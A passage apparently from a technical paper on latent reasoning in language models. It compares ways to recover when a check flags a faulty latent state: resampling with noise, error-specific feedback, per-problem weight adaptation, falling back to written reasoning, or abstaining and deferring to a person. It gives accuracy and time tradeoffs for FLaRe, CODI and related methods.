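The simplest response is to compute the state again, but this does nothing if the system is deterministic. The sender in Cheng and colleagues' LatentMAS tests was deterministic, so repeating its computation would return the same faulty cache. Coconut, CODI and PCCoT are also deterministic. Ouali and colleagues added noise to each of these three to get 16 different states per question. This raised the share of questions with at least one right answer by no more than 4.6 percentage points, and taking a majority vote lowered accuracy. FLaRe starts each state from random noise, and 16 attempts raised the same share by 14.7 to 16.6 points when a decoder wrote out the solutions. A good check could therefore improve accuracy more with FLaRe than with the other three.

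A per-condition check can also identify the specific error. Before the second attempt, the system could give the model the correction that each box weighs 15 pounds, not 16. RCoT got better results when its feedback identified the error than when it indicated only that the answer was wrong.

A second option is to adapt the model's weights, which ReLAT does for every problem. On AIME 2024 this added 734 seconds per problem. Adapting the weights only for the 14% of states that fail the check in the example above would reduce the average extra time to about 103 seconds, plus the time the check takes. After the update, the model would have to compute a new state, and a decoder that had no part in the training would have to score it.

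The system could also switch from latent reasoning to a written solution for that question, which would allow a check like RCoT's. This would lose some of the time that latent reasoning saves. In the tests by Ouali and colleagues, the fastest version of FLaRe took about a quarter as long as written reasoning and reached 97% of its accuracy. If 14% of questions also needed a written solution, the system would still be about 2.5 times as fast as writing out every solution, before counting the time for the check. The saving would be smaller for CODI, which was only twice as fast as written reasoning.

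Finally, the model can decline to answer or pass the question to a person. This avoids replacing a right answer with a wrong one, but in the example it would withhold 95 answers based on sound states to stop 45 based on faulty ones. That might be worthwhile if a real truck were approaching the bridge, but probably not for a homework problem.
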